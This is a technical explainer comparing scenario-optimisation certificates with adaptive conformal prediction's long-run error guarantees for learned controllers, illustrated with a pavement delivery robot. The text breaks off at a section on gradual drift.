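# Safety guarantees for learned controllers: a probability bound for each design versus a long-run error rate under arbitrary change

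## Two promises about a learned controller

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into actions, such as how hard to brake or which way to steer. Engineers traditionally derive it from equations that describe the machine. A learned controller is instead trained on data, often as a neural network, and can handle settings that nobody knows how to describe with equations. It can also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey of statistical methods for such systems, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) attribute this fragility to the difficulty of the training problem, differences between training and deployment, and a lack of robustness in the models. Checking every possible behaviour usually takes too much computation, so engineers often settle for a statistical guarantee.

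A *per-certificate guarantee* bounds the probability that one finished design breaks its safety constraint, provided the environment stays as it was when the engineers collected their data. A *long-run guarantee* holds however the environment changes, but it bounds only the fraction of time steps in error over a long period, not the chance of an error at any single step.

### A delivery robot

One example is a robot that carries parcels along city pavements. Each delivery is one episode of 1,000 control steps. At each step the robot reads its sensors and picks a speed and direction. Its safety constraint is to stay at least half a metre from every pedestrian. A learned controller normally drives, and a slow, conservative backup controller takes over when a monitor classifies the learned controller's plan as unsafe.

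At each step, a model predicts where the nearest pedestrian will be one step later, and the monitor draws a disc around that point. If the planned move would bring the robot within half a metre of the disc, the backup controller stops the robot.

A delivery counts as a violation if the robot comes too close to someone at any point, and a control step counts as an error if the pedestrian turns up outside the disc. An error doesn't always lead to a violation, since the pedestrian may have stepped away from the robot. A violation can also happen without an error if the backup controller brakes too late.

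### The guarantees in words and symbols

Suppose an engineer records or simulates N deliveries and uses them to tune the controller, or to test one that is already finished. Each sampled situation is a *scenario*. Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *The scenario approach*, give the homelier example of a heating controller, where the relevant situation includes the outdoor temperature, the number of people in the building and the windows that happen to be open. For the robot, a scenario is a whole delivery, with its route, its weather, its pedestrians and the noise in the sensors. After this stage the design stays fixed. Its *violation probability*, V, is the chance that a fresh delivery under this design ends in a violation. The per-certificate guarantee is then: with confidence 1−β over the scenarios drawn, this design fails on at most a fraction ε of future deliveries. In symbols,

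Pr(V ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − β,

where the probability refers to the draw of the N scenarios.

A per-certificate guarantee requires scenarios that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) and an environment that is stationary. A *distribution* assigns a probability to every kind of delivery that the robot might face. Scenarios are *i.i.d.* if they all come from one distribution and none carries information about another. Ten deliveries from a single rainy afternoon are not i.i.d., because rain during the first makes rain during the second very likely. The environment is *stationary* if deliveries in deployment come from the same distribution as the scenarios. The guarantee must also be stated per delivery rather than per step, because steps within a delivery are far from independent. For example, a pedestrian at step 401 stands close to where she stood at step 400.

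Both the next delivery and the scenarios are random, and *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) therefore uses the term "double-level-of-probability approach". V measures the risk from the next delivery. Another sample of scenarios would have led to another design with another V. Once the engineer has drawn the sample, V is fixed but unknown. The parameter β is the allowed probability of an unlucky draw. In *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) mention the extreme case of drawing the same constraint N times. They also point out that making β very small requires few extra scenarios, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/β.

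In one of their examples, Campi and his co-authors designed a device that cancels noise in a system with four imprecisely known parameters. They sampled 5,206 versions of the system, optimised the device against all of them, and obtained a design whose output variance stays below 1.16 for all but at most 1 per cent of the possible systems, with a β of one in ten billion. They sampled uniformly from a range they specified themselves, so the 1 per cent is a share of that range, not of the systems an engineer would meet in practice. They explain that the distribution sometimes describes how likely the situations are and sometimes only how much weight the designer gives them. For the robot, the bound on V will apply to real deliveries only if those weights match how likely the situations are.

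The long-run guarantee concerns the monitor's forecasts. Let err_t equal 1 if step t is in error and 0 if it is not, with t running on from one delivery to the next. Over T steps, the fraction of steps in error approaches a target α, whatever happens:

(err_1 + err_2 + … + err_T) / T → α as T grows, for every sequence of data.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proved this for *adaptive conformal inference* (ACI), a rule that widens the disc after an error and narrows it after a success. The guarantee holds under *arbitrary shift*, meaning that the data may follow any sequence, random or not. For example, the city may close a bridge and push cyclists onto the pavement. Children may discover that the robot stops when they jump in front of it, and keep doing it. They are then an adversary who sees past decisions and picks the next situation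 in response. The guarantee does require that the algorithm observe where the pedestrian actually went after each step, and that it be free to draw a disc that covers everything or no disc at all.

| | Per-certificate guarantee | Long-run guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| What is random | The N scenarios and the next delivery | Nothing has to be |
| What it controls | V, the violation probability of one fixed design | The fraction of steps in error |
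| Unit | One delivery of 1,000 steps | One control step |
| Assumption about the data | i.i.d. scenarios, stationary environment | None |
| Numbers for the robot | ε = 0.01, β = one in a million | α = 0.01, γ = 0.005 |

The last number, γ, is ACI's step size, which sets how strongly the algorithm reacts to each outcome. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments because that value kept the algorithm fairly stable but still let it adapt to the shifts they observed.

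The two guarantees differ even when ε and α have the same value. An ε of 0.01 limits failed deliveries to one in a hundred, while an α of 0.01 means errors at one step in a hundred, or an average of ten per delivery. ε is also only an upper limit, so a design with V far below it still meets the guarantee. ACI moves the error rate towards α from above or below, so if the discs have contained every pedestrian for a while, the algorithm shrinks them until errors return.

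Neither guarantee measures usefulness. A robot that never leaves the depot has a V of zero. A monitor could repeatedly draw a disc as large as the city for 99 steps and no disc on the hundredth. If a pedestrian is always present, it would err on exactly one step in a hundred, but the robot would stand still for 99 steps and then drive as if no one were there. Whether a real algorithm does better depends on how good its forecasts are and how it adjusts the disc, which the long-run average doesn't show.

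### Scores, prediction sets and coverage

The disc is a simple *prediction set*, a set meant to contain the next outcome. A *score* measures how badly an outcome fits the prediction. For the robot, it is the distance between the forecast position and the true one. The disc holds every position whose score is at most some threshold. *Coverage* is the event that the pedestrian ends up inside the disc, so a step in error is a step without coverage.

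Conformal prediction is a family of methods for choosing that threshold from past scores. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) describe the basic recipe in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The engineer fits the forecasting model on one part of the data, computes scores on the n cases in the other part, and sets the threshold to the kth smallest score, where k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up. Suppose the engineer sets aside 999 deliveries and picks one step at random from each. With α at 0.01, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 0.8 metres, the disc has that radius, and at a randomly chosen step of a new delivery it contains the pedestrian with at least 99 per cent probability. If the forecasting model is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the disc will be large.

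This result holds even when the data are not i.i.d., as long as they are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely, so the order carries no information. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, but so are deliveries drawn without replacement from a finite log, which depend on one another because each draw changes what remains.

That dependence can matter a great deal. Suppose exactly one of 100 logged deliveries contains a violation. An engineer shuffles the log, inspects the first 99 deliveries and treats the last as a future delivery. Before the inspection, the chance that the last delivery contains the violation is 1 per cent. If the first 99 are clean, the chance is 100 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is correct as an average over all shuffles, but it is no use to an engineer who has seen 99 clean deliveries.

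Statisticians separate *marginal coverage*, which averages over the calibration data and the next outcome together, from *training-conditional coverage*, the probability that the set built from the observed data contains the next outcome. Lindemann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated robot that has to reach two places located by noisy sensors. They asked for 95 per cent coverage and repeated the experiment 500 times with fresh calibration data. Overall coverage was 96.3, 94.7 and 95.7 per cent with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration samples respectively. Coverage from a single calibration can be further from 95 per cent. For i.i.d. data with continuous scores, training-conditional coverage follows a beta distribution, whose standard deviation in this example is about two percentage points with 100 samples and 0.7 with 1,000.

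An engineer who wants protection against an unlucky calibration set can make the disc slightly larger, so that with confidence 1−β over the calibration data, coverage is at least 1−α. This step requires i.i.d. data, as the example of the exchangeable log illustrates. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the ranked scores must converge to their true values as the sample grows, and exchangeability alone does not ensure that.

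The two-layer guarantee has the same form as the one for scenarios. In *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) proved that a suitable choice of score turns a conformal result into a known bound on the average violation probability of a scenario design. They also recovered the conformal guarantees from scenario theory by treating the ranking of scores as a small scenario problem. Conformal methods can support a per-certificate guarantee when the data are i.i.d., and their adaptive versions give a long-run guarantee under arbitrary shift.

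### Robust control and online learning

Per-certificate guarantees grew out of robust control, in which engineers design for the worst case within a set of possible conditions. That set is usually infinite, and each condition in it adds a constraint. The resulting optimisation problem is often NP-hard, so in practice it cannot be solved both exactly and efficiently. A *chance constraint* relaxes the problem by letting the design fail with a probability of up to ε. In 2005 and 2006 Calafiore and Campi proposed replacing the infinite family of constraints with N randomly drawn ones, which became the scenario approach. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) describes it as essentially a randomised algorithm for chance-constrained problems.

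Campi and colleagues remark in their 2021 review that many control scientists still see the theory as a way to work out sample sizes, although it has become a general framework for making decisions from data. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses it in predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead, and each scenario is one sampled course of the disturbances over the planning period. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) equates the violation probability with a policy's risk in an environment that was not in the sample, which is close to the delivery robot's case.

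Long-run guarantees come from the study of sequential prediction. Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction for exchangeable data, including data that arrive one item at a time. Online learning studies algorithms that predict, see the outcome and adjust, and its proofs often have to hold for every possible sequence. Gibbs and Candès combined the two in 2021. Their motivating examples were financial markets that shift after new legislation or major world events, and prediction models that move into new surroundings. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) classes their rule as gradient descent, the standard online-learning technique of taking small steps that reduce a measure of error. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates judge that long-run coverage is the best one can generally hope for when nothing is assumed about the data.

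An engineer seldom knows in advance which of the two situations the robot will face. For this reason, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, study both guarantees on the same stream of predictions. They find that holding the long-run error rate very close to its target makes coverage at individual steps less accurate when the data are i.i.d.

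## How a scenario certificate bounds the risk of one design

The scenario approach uses the same N scenarios to choose a design and to bound its violation probability. The engineer draws the scenarios, finds the design that best meets her objective among those that would have worked in all of them, and computes the bound from N and the number of quantities she was free to choose. She doesn't need to know the distribution that produced the scenarios.

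### From scenarios to a design

Suppose the engineer leaves the delivery robot's learned controller unchanged and sets only a safety margin, an extra distance the robot keeps from pedestrians. A larger margin makes the robot slower. She replays N recorded deliveries in a simulator and notes the smallest margin that would have avoided a violation in each. If every larger margin would have worked too, the best design is the largest of these N margins.

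She could also set ten margins, one for each kind of place, such as crossings, bus stops and school gates. Each delivery then requires a minimum margin in every kind of place on its route, and she minimises the sum of the ten margins subject to all these requirements. The general problem is:

minimise cᵀx subject to x ∈ X₁, x ∈ X₂, …, x ∈ X_N.

Here x is a list of d decision variables, cᵀx is the cost of the design, and X_i is the set of designs that avoid a violation in scenario i. The program is *convex* if every X_i is a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two designs that work in a scenario also works in it. The margins satisfy this condition. The weights of a neural network usually don't, because averaging the weights of two networks that work can produce a network that fails.

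Standard software can solve the problem when it has only N constraints. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, tried this on a two-variable problem whose worst-case solution they could also compute exactly. With 19,999 sampled constraints, the minimum objective value was −1.5594, compared with −1.5590 for the design that satisfies every constraint.

### Why a few scenarios decide the design

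In the example with ten margins, at most ten deliveries determine the design, because each margin equals the highest requirement for its kind of place. Deleting all the other deliveries would not change the design. A scenario whose removal changes the solution is a *support scenario*. Campi and Garatti's *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* gives the example of the smallest disc that contains 1,650 random points. The disc has three decision variables, two for its centre and one for its radius, and at most three points determine it. Two are enough if they lie far apart and all the others lie near the midpoint between them.

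Calafiore and Campi proved that a convex program with d variables has at most d support scenarios. A short version of their argument uses the fact that any d+1 points in d−1 dimensions can be split into two groups so that some weighted average of one group equals some weighted average of the other (Radon's theorem).

If a program had d+1 support scenarios, removing any one of them, scenario k, would allow a cheaper design x_k that satisfies every constraint except number k. We can move each x_k in a straight line towards the original optimum until all d+1 designs have the same cost, still below the optimum's. By convexity, each still satisfies every constraint except possibly its own. Designs with equal cost lie in a space of d−1 dimensions, so by Radon's theorem the d+1 designs can be split into two groups, A and B, such that some design is a weighted average of the designs in A and also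 of those in B. By convexity again, this design satisfies every constraint whose number is not in A, and every constraint whose number is not in B. No number is in both groups, so the design satisfies all the constraints and costs less than the optimum, which is impossible.

This limit leads directly to a bound on the average risk. Take N+1 deliveries, leave out one at a time, compute a design from the other N, and check it on the delivery left out. The check can fail only if that delivery is a support scenario of the full set, so at most d of the N+1 checks fail. All the deliveries come from the same distribution, and a future delivery is no different from the one left out. Therefore

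E[V] ≤ d/(N+1),

where E[V] is the average violation probability over all the data sets that the engineer might have drawn. With ten margins and 999 deliveries, the average is at most 1 per cent.

To cover single designs, Calafiore and Campi used Markov's inequality, by which the chance that V exceeds ε is at most E[V]/ε. With ten margins, an ε of 0.01 and a β of one in a million, the engineer would need about a billion deliveries to use this bound.

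### The tail bound

In 2008 Campi and Garatti published a much sharper result, which holds for every convex program with d variables, apart from some technical conditions:

Pr(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N,i) εⁱ (1−ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d−1.

C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. The right-hand side is the probability that a coin that lands heads with probability ε shows fewer than d heads in N tosses. To get a certificate, the engineer picks ε and β and increases N until this probability is at most β.

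The case d = 1 has a short proof. Assume that required margins vary continuously, and let q be the value that the required margin exceeds in a fraction ε of all deliveries. The design is the largest required margin among the N recorded deliveries. Its V is above ε only if all N required margins are below q. Each is below q with probability 1−ε, and the deliveries are independent, so all N are below q with probability (1−ε)^N. This equals the sum above, which has only the i = 0 term when d = 1.

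For larger d, Campi and Garatti start with *fully supported* problems, which always have exactly d support scenarios. Let α be the violation probability of the design that d given scenarios produce on their own. These d are the support scenarios of a larger sample of m exactly if the design satisfies all the other m−d, which has probability (1−α)^(m−d). Exactly one of the C(m,d) groups of d scenarios is the support group, and each is equally likely to be it, so the average of (1−α)^(m−d) must equal 1/C(m,d) for every m. The only distribution of α that meets all these conditions is Pr(α ≤ t) = t^d. Integrating over the cases where α is above ε then gives the formula as an equality. All fully supported problems therefore have the same distribution of V. For other convex problems, Campi and Garatti proved that the same sum is an upper bound.

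The sum has no simple inverse, but N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) is always enough. O'Sullivan and colleagues use a slightly sharper rule, with d−1 in place of d. The table compares the methods for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶.

| | One margin (d = 1) | Ten margins (d = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest N by the tail bound | 1,375 | 3,260 |
| N by the simple rule | 2,964 | 4,764 |
| N by the average bound and Markov's inequality | 99,999,999 | 999,999,999 |
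| Limit on E[V] at the smallest N | 0.07% | 0.31% |

For ten margins, lowering β from one in 100,000 to one in a million raises N only from 2,942 to 3,260. Lowering ε raises N much more, because N grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so certificates for extremely rare failures need a lot of data. With β at one in 100,000, Campi and Garatti list 2,942 scenarios for an ε of 0.01 and 29,513 for an ε of 0.001.

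The tail bound also indicates how often a single design may exceed the bound on the average. With ten margins and 999 deliveries, E[V] is at most 1 per cent, but if the problem is fully supported, the engineer's own design has a 46 per cent chance of having a V above 1 per cent. With 3,260 deliveries, that chance falls below one in a million.

### What the certificate covers

Each design has its own V. If the engineer retrains the controller or changes a margin by hand, she has a new design, and the old certificate doesn't apply to it.

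β, by contrast, describes the procedure. If a million engineers each drew their own 3,260 deliveries and computed their own ten margins, on average at most one of them would end up with a V above 1 per cent. The scenarios alone can't tell an engineer whether she is the unlucky one, and β is not the probability that her particular robot is unsafe. A tiny β also covers nothing except bad luck in the draw. A bug in the simulator or a log with many deliveries from the same afternoon is much more likely than one in a million, and either could make the certificate worthless.

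If the engineer certifies several designs and deploys the one that looks best, she has to add up the βs, since any of the certificates could be wrong. With ten designs, this hardly matters if each β is one in a million, but if each is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong could be as high as 10 per cent.

V is also an average over situations. Suppose that 5 per cent of deliveries take place in heavy rain, and that the robot fails on one in five of these and never fails in other weather. Its V is then 1 per cent, but its risk in heavy rain is 20 per cent, which the certificate does not show. The engineer could certify the robot separately for heavy rain, but with ten margins she would need 3,260 deliveries in those conditions, and collecting them would take about 65,000 deliveries in all.

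The optimisation does not penalise such concentrations of risk, and allowing them sometimes lowers the cost a lot. Calafiore and Campi construct an extreme case in which accounting for one condition, with a probability of one in a million, raises the cost to 1,000,000. A design that is allowed to ignore this condition has zero cost and a tiny V, but it fails every time the condition occurs.

Even a small V can make a violation likely over many deliveries. If deliveries are independent and V is exactly 0.01, the chance of at least one violation in 100 deliveries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the engineer would need a V of about 0.0001, and certifying it would take roughly 100 times as many scenarios.

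### Discarding scenarios and conformal prediction

A single unusual delivery, such as one where a pedestrian ran straight at the robot, may require a huge margin. To avoid this, the engineer can decide in advance to discard k scenarios. If the design is a single margin, she would discard the k deliveries that require the largest margins and set the design to the (k+1)th largest required margin.

The distribution of V follows from order statistics, the theory of sorted random samples. For each recorded delivery, let u be the probability that a fresh delivery requires a larger margin. If requirements vary continuously, these N values of u are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The delivery with the highest requirement has the smallest u, so V is the (k+1)th smallest of N uniform numbers. It exceeds ε exactly when at most k of the N numbers fall below ε:

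Pr(V > ε) = Σ C(N,i) εⁱ (1−ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to k.

Statisticians call this the beta distribution with parameters k+1 and N−k. Its mean is (k+1)/(N+1).

This derivation does not require the numbers to be margins. Split conformal prediction chooses the threshold for its prediction set in the same way, by sorting N scores and taking the (N−k)th smallest, so the set's error probability, given the calibration data, has the same beta distribution. O'Sullivan and colleagues write this choice as a scenario program with one variable and remove the highest remaining score k times. Their result is an equality because every score they discard lies above the final threshold.

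The monitor's disc uses the 990th smallest of 999 scores as its threshold, so k is 9. The disc's error probability at a random step has a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 990, as does V for a fully supported design with ten variables and 999 scenarios. The chance that the true error probability is above 1 per cent is therefore again 46 per cent. To reduce this chance to at most 5 per cent, an engineer should use the 995th smallest score.

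Discarding scenarios weakens the bound more when the design has more than one variable. O'Sullivan and colleagues note that, for a general method of discarding, the sum runs up to k+d−1 and the bound has an extra factor of C(k+d−1, k). For ten margins and nine discarded deliveries, that factor is 48,620. An engineer can avoid this factor by removing scenarios in batches of d, where each batch is exactly the current set of support scenarios.

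Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, also claim an equivalence between scenario optimisation and conformal prediction. They study reachable sets, which contain the states that a system may be in after a given time. Their Proposition 1 is meant to give the number of samples S and the ε at which both methods keep the same samples. In the version they use, before rounding, the number of discarded samples is k = (S+1)ε − 1, and ε solves

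ε² − 2ε(1 + S ln(1/β)) + 1 = 0.

For 1,000 samples and a β of one in a million, this makes ε about 0.000036 and k about −0.96, which is impossible because k is the number of samples the engineer discards. The same problem arises for every S when β is below about 0.6, which includes any value an engineer would want. Dietrich and colleagues report that solving their two conditions together is numerically unstable, and they don't use the solution in their experiments. The equivalence is still correct, because the derivation by O'Sullivan and colleagues fixes k first and doesn't need this formula.

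In the experiments of Dietrich and colleagues, conformal prediction shrank the reachable set more than the scenario method did, mostly because the scenario method had a stricter target. With 1,047 samples and an error rate of 5 per cent, conformal prediction reduced the set's volume by 3.2, while the scenario method discarded six samples and reduced it by only 0.2. Dietrich and colleagues set the conformal threshold for an average error of 5 per cent, which leaves 51 samples outside the set, but they required the scenario method to keep the error below 5 per cent with a β of one in a billion. A conformal threshold with the same β and the same k would give the same set as the scenario method.

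### Testing a finished controller

A neural network may have a million weights, so a bound that grows with the number of decision variables would be useless for it, even if the problem were convex. The simplest alternative is a *holdout test*. The engineer finishes the controller first, runs it on M fresh deliveries that played no part in the design, and counts the violations, k. Her bound on V is the largest value e for which k or fewer violations would still have a probability of at least β:

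Σ C(M,j) eʲ (1−e)^(M−j) ≥ β, summed over j from 0 to k.

This is the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval. It is valid because V is fixed during the test. The bound falls below V only if the count is so low that a controller with this V would produce that count or a lower one with probability below β. The bound's validity does not depend on convexity or the number of weights.

With no violations in 1,375 deliveries and a β of one in a million, the bound is just under 1 per cent. With nine violations, the engineer needs 3,260 deliveries for the same bound. These sample sizes match those in the table because the calculation is the same.

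*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) applies a bound of this form to a neural network that estimates from which starting states a system can stay safe. In one example, three cars move at constant speed and must avoid one another. Nine variables describe the state, too many for the usual grid-based computation. Lin and Bansal sampled starting states that the network classified as safe, simulated the learned controller from each, and counted the collisions. Their earlier method could certify a region only if no sampled state in it led to a collision. Allowing a few collisions raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81 but lowered the guaranteed share of safe starting states from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent. They set β to 10⁻¹⁶.

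They justified the bound in two ways, first as a scenario program that discards the k collisions they observed, and then as conformal prediction with an error level of (k+1)/(N+1). In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025, also listed by the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning), Coppola and Mazo object that the conformal justification is invalid because the theorem requires the engineer to fix the error level before she sees the data. O'Sullivan and colleagues raise the same objection to choosing the number of discarded scenarios after seeing the data.

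Coppola and Mazo illustrate the problem with a calibration set of only two cases. Suppose the engineer tests two deliveries and sets the conformal level so that the prediction for the next one is "safe" if at least one test went well, and "safe or violation" if both failed. The theorem then guarantees, for instance, that with a probability of at least 81 per cent over the two tests, the prediction is right about the next delivery at least 10 per cent of the time. Now let V be 0.95. Both tests fail with a probability of 90 per cent, and the prediction is then "safe or violation", which can't be wrong. The guarantee holds, but only because the prediction usually rules nothing out. The 81 per cent refers to how often the prediction set is good enough, including when it rules nothing out, so an engineer who saw one safe delivery and one violation would be mistaken to conclude with 81 per cent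 confidence that V is at most 0.9.

Coppola and Mazo recommend ordinary binomial confidence intervals instead. If the engineer fixed the safe region before the test, Lin and Bansal's ε is still a valid bound, because they solve the same inequality as the holdout test. But their claim that the safe share of the region follows a beta distribution is wrong. The region stays the same whatever the test shows, so its safe share is a fixed number. The beta distribution applies to a threshold that depends on the data.

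An engineer who wants to choose the threshold after looking at the scores can use a *union bound*. With K samples, k can take K+1 values, from 0 to K. She gives each value an equal share, β/(K+1), of the allowed error. All K+1 statements then hold together with confidence 1−β, so she can pick any of them. Dietrich and colleagues measured how much this correction loosens the bound, using a β of one in a billion. With 1,500 samples, the average bound was 2.26 per cent for the holdout test and 2.80 per cent for conformal prediction with the union bound. With 15,000 samples, the bounds were 0.73 and 0.84 per cent. For the robot with 1,375 clean deliveries and a β of one in a million, the correction would raise the bound from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent. The correction is worthwhile if the engineer needs to adjust the prediction set, but if she only wants to know how safe a finished controller is, the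 holdout test is simpler and gives a tighter bound.

### Certifying a learned design without a test set

The engineer can't train on deliveries held out for a test, which may make the controller worse if data are scarce. Newer scenario theory avoids this by counting the decisive scenarios after training. If the learning algorithm would have produced the same controller from a small part of the data, the remaining scenarios act much like a test, even though the engineer didn't set them aside.

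Most learning algorithms don't have this property, because every training example shifts the weights a little. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, by Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, describes a way to give any learning algorithm this property. The engineer starts with an initial controller and an empty training list. She checks the controller on all N scenarios, adds the one with the worst violation to the list, and retrains on the list alone. She repeats this, checking only the scenarios not on the list, until the controller satisfies the constraint in all of them.

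If the final list contains k scenarios, then with confidence 1−β the controller's V is at most the value of ε between k/N and 1 that solves

(β/N) Σ [C(m,k)/C(N,k)] (1−ε)^(−(N−m)) = 1, summed over m from k to N−1.

This equation doesn't include the number of weights or any condition on the learning algorithm. A controller with a million weights gets a good certificate if a few dozen scenarios are enough to train it. The engineer learns k, and therefore ε, only at the end, so the certificate requires some extra data. If the initial controller already passes every scenario, k is 0, and she needs 1,654 scenarios for an ε of 0.01 and a β of one in a million. A holdout test without violations needs 1,375 for the same ε and β.

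Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with conformal prediction and a holdout test. Each method had to draw a small region that contains the final state of an oscillator with a random starting point, given 2,000 samples and a β of 1 per cent. They repeated the experiment 2,000 times. Pick-to-Learn used 200 of the samples for its initial region, and its bound on V averaged 3.4 per cent. They tuned the other two methods to give about the same bound or a better one.

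| | Average volume of the region | Average true V |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 0.362 | 0.7% |
| Conformal prediction | 0.410 | 2.3% |
| Holdout test | 0.405 | 2.7% |

Pick-to-Learn produced a smaller region that also failed less often. The comparison favoured the other methods, because Paccagnan and colleagues tried nine ways of splitting the data for each and reported the best result. They point out that an engineer who did this with conformal prediction would have to add up the βs for all nine splits, which would lower her confidence from 99 to 91 per cent.

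The problem was small, however, with only two state variables and no neural network. The bound of 3.4 per cent was also almost five times the true V, so an engineer relying only on the certificate would have greatly overestimated the region's risk. For a large network, the main difficulty is likely to be computation, since the method retrains the controller every time it adds a scenario to the list. If simulating deliveries takes little computation and training takes a lot, a holdout test is more practical.

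## Why the certificate depends on an unchanged environment

With ten margins, at most ten of the N+1 leave-one-out checks behind a scenario certificate fail, even if the deliveries come from different cities and seasons. To make a claim about the next delivery, the engineer must also assume that it is no more likely than any other to be one whose check fails.

### Where the proof uses the assumption

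Calafiore (2026), in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*, gives a proof that separates the logical step from the assumption about probability. Suppose a problem always has exactly ten support scenarios, and the engineer has 3,260 recorded deliveries. Adding 100 future deliveries makes a pool of 3,360. The design passes on all 100 future deliveries if and only if the pool's ten support scenarios are all among the recorded ones. This follows from logic alone. Calafiore then assumes that every way of splitting the pool into 3,260 recorded and 100 future deliveries is equally likely, which gives a 74 per cent probability that the design passes on all 100. Repeating the calculation for every number of future deliveries determines the whole distribution of V.

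The splits are equally likely only if the recorded deliveries are interchangeable with one another and with future deliveries. These conditions can fail separately, with different consequences.

Suppose the engineer sets a single margin from 1,375 deliveries, enough for an ε of 0.01 and a β of one in a million. She recorded 25 deliveries on each of 55 afternoons, and all the deliveries on one afternoon require the same margin because the weather and the crowds are the same. She then has only 55 independent scenarios. V is still the robot's risk on a fresh delivery, but the chance that it exceeds 1 per cent is 0.99⁵⁵, or 58 per cent, far above the intended one in a million. More data can fix this if they come from enough different afternoons. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) extends scenario bounds to dependent scenarios, which is one way to handle such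 data without discarding any. It still assumes stationarity, because otherwise there is no single violation probability to bound.

Suppose the scenarios are independent, but the city allows electric scooters on pavements after the engineer has finished recording. The robot fails whenever it meets one, which happens on 30 per cent of deliveries. The certificate is still correct for the city without scooters, and β is still one in a million. But V no longer measures the robot's risk, and recording more deliveries from the city without scooters would not fix this.

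### If the environment changes by a limited amount

A certificate can still hold after the environment changes if the engineer knows a limit on the size of the change. The simplest measure of that size is the *total variation distance* between the distributions before and after the change, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

Let P be the distribution of the recorded deliveries, Q the distribution in deployment, and δ the total variation distance between them. For a given design, let F be the set of deliveries on which it fails. Then V = P(F), and the failure probability in deployment is Q(F). Since F is an event like any other,

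Q(F) ≤ P(F) + δ = V + δ.

With confidence 1−β, the robot therefore fails on at most a fraction ε + δ of deliveries. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the bound is 0.06. The inequality holds for every design at once, so β stays the same. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the corresponding result for conformal prediction, both for average coverage and for the set built from a particular calibration sample.

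The bound of 6 per cent is nearly tight. If a new kind of delivery replaces 5 per cent of the old ones at random and the robot always fails on it, V rises from 1 to 5.95 per cent. Using about ten times as many deliveries lowers ε from 0.01 to 0.001 but reduces the bound only from 6 to 5.1 per cent.

An engineer who knows more about the change can get a tighter bound. Suppose the robot that fails only in heavy rain, with a V of 1 per cent, moves to a city where 20 per cent of deliveries take place in heavy rain instead of 5 per cent, and nothing else differs. The total variation distance is 0.15, so the bound above gives 16 per cent. But no kind of delivery has become more than four times as likely, so the failure probability can be at most four times as high, or 4 per cent, which is also the actual failure probability in this case.

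*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses such a ratio to test AI systems on tasks drawn from a different distribution than the one in deployment. The ratio must be known and bounded. A tester with access to the deployment distribution can keep the ratio at or below B by drawing a share 1/B of the test tasks from that distribution. The requirement excludes cases like the scooters, which make the ratio infinite because they had no chance of appearing in the recorded deliveries.

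Total variation can also exaggerate a harmless change. Suppose the robot's old sensor reports distances in whole centimetres, while a new one reports 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and so on. The two sensors never give the same reading, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. But for a design that depends on a single threshold, only the share of readings above the threshold matters. The largest difference in that share over all thresholds is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, which may be tiny here. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses it to tighten coverage bounds for conformal prediction. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) uses a one-sided version to correct a simulator's failure bounds for the gap between simulated and real costs.

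All these corrections need a value for δ, which the original scenarios can't provide. The engineer would have recorded the same deliveries whether or not the city was about to allow scooters. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, estimate the loss of coverage from samples collected after the change. They avoid total variation because it is impractical to estimate without knowing the densities of both distributions.

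Even with deployment data, some changes are hard to detect. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines classifiers that may decline to answer. In one test, the inputs looked the same as before, but the correct answers to them had changed. Monitoring detected a 2.5 per cent shift of this kind only 11.3 per cent of the time within 2,000 probes. For the robot, a comparable change would be pedestrians who look the same to its cameras but now walk differently.

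If the engineer can observe violations in deployment, she doesn't need δ. She can run a new holdout test under the new conditions, and its bound will hold until conditions change again.

### Gradual drift

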